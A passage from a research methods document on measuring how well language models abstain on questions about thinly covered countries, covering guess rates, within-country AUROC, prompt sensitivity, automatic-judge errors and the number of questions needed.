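For each region, the report should give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the guess rate and the within-country AUROC. The table shows why the share of abstentions alone is not enough. Its two hypothetical models would each get 30 of 100 questions about Chad right if they had to answer them all.

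| Behaviour in Chad | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate | Right answers withheld | AUROC within Chad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains at random | 12 | 28 | 60 | 32% | 18 of 30 | 0.50 |
| Abstains when its confidence is low | 24 | 14 | 62 | 18% | 6 of 30 | 0.80 |

The two models abstain almost equally often, but one gives twice as many right answers as the other and half as many wrong ones. A report should also give the share of invented places that the model treated as real, and its results on the control questions.

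Test results depend on the prompt. In *Know2Guess*, shorter instructions raised Llama-3-8B's abstention on the constructed questions from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on real questions fell from 41% to 37%. Researchers should therefore choose the wording in advance and repeat the test with at least one other prompt. Otherwise, a difference between two models may reflect only how each responds to that prompt.

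### Abstaining on known facts

Existing tests define needless abstention too broadly, because abstention is needless only if the model would have answered correctly. HalluLens counts any refusal to answer a question that Wikipedia answers, and *Know2Guess* counts any abstention on an answerable question. Qwen3-8B abstained on 36% of the answerable questions, but it probably didn't know the answers to many of those, since it was right on only 54% of the real questions it attempted.

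*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) estimates this by asking again without the option "Unknown", so that the model must choose between true and false. If it knows a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$P = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 2P - 1$$

The models knew the answers to an estimated 32% of the sampled questions they declined to answer, ranging from 5% to 67% depending on the model and dataset. The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is right half the time. If the model holds a false belief, it will be right less often, and the estimate will be too low.

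Short free-text answers avoid most of this problem, because a model is unlikely to guess the year a district got its council. In the proposed test, an abstention counts as needless if the model answered the same question correctly in nearly all of its separate attempts. Researchers should report the rate of needless abstentions for each country, because a developer could otherwise reduce wrong answers about Chad by making the model abstain on every question about the country, including those it can answer.

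### Errors by the automatic judge

When there are thousands of free-text replies, researchers usually use another model to classify each one as right, wrong or an abstention. *AbstentionBench* used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample and found 83% of the abstentions. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have biased its verdicts towards that label.

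A judge that mistakes abstentions for wrong answers inflates the guess rate. Suppose a model gives 30 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 40 abstentions on questions about Chad. Its guess rate is 43%, but if the judge counted 17% of the abstentions as wrong answers, the measured rate would be about 53%.

Judging correctness is probably harder for thinly covered places. A judge usually has the reference answer but must still decide whether an older name or another spelling refers to the same village. It may reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form or accept the name of a neighbouring place. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about Chad and gets 70 wrong. If the judge accepts 7 of those wrong answers, measured accuracy rises from 30% to 37%, and measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to about 0.74, assuming the mistakes are unrelated to confidence. Afolabi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to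 judge all the models, including itself, and left a human check for later work.

Errors can also cluster in one country. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a filter that flagged refusals mainly by searching for typical phrases. A hand check of one dataset found that 63 of the 67 flagged replies were refusals, but all four mistakes were long, substantive answers to prompts about North Korea. A filter that is accurate overall can therefore still be unreliable for the country under study.

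People who know the region and its languages should check a random sample of the judge's verdicts from every country, without seeing which model wrote each reply. The sample should include replies that the judge did not flag as abstentions, because checking only flagged replies can't reveal missed abstentions. Writing lists of accepted names and spellings before the test would prevent some of the errors.

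### How many questions a test needs

For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. For the difference between two countries, it is about 14 points, so the test could detect the gap between Nigeria and the United Kingdom but not a gap of five points.

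Related questions carry less information than independent ones. For Nigeria, 81 of the 100 answers that Afolabi and colleagues used come from a single survey report, so a model that had memorised a few of its tables could answer many of the questions. If questions come in groups of five and results within a group have a correlation of 0.25, 100 questions give as much information as 50 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 to 14 points. Repeated replies to the same question also don't count as separate questions. Wilcox and colleagues handle this by resampling whole questions, keeping both versions and all repeated replies together.

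Within-country AUROC needs more data because it requires enough right and wrong answers. With 30 right and 70 wrong answers about Chad, a model whose confidence is random would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. An AUROC of 0.60, the average Grimbly found in African languages, would be indistinguishable from chance. With 400 questions and the same accuracy, the range narrows to 0.44–0.56. Well-covered countries can need even more questions, since a model that gets 90 of 100 right leaves only ten wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

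Asking 400 questions about each of 20 thinly covered countries would require verifying 8,000 answers. A smaller test could use 100 questions per country, with the AUROC calculated within each country and then averaged. The margin of error for that average would be about 0.03, assuming similar accuracy across countries and independent questions. The test could show whether a model can generally detect which facts it lacks about such places, but it could not rank the countries.
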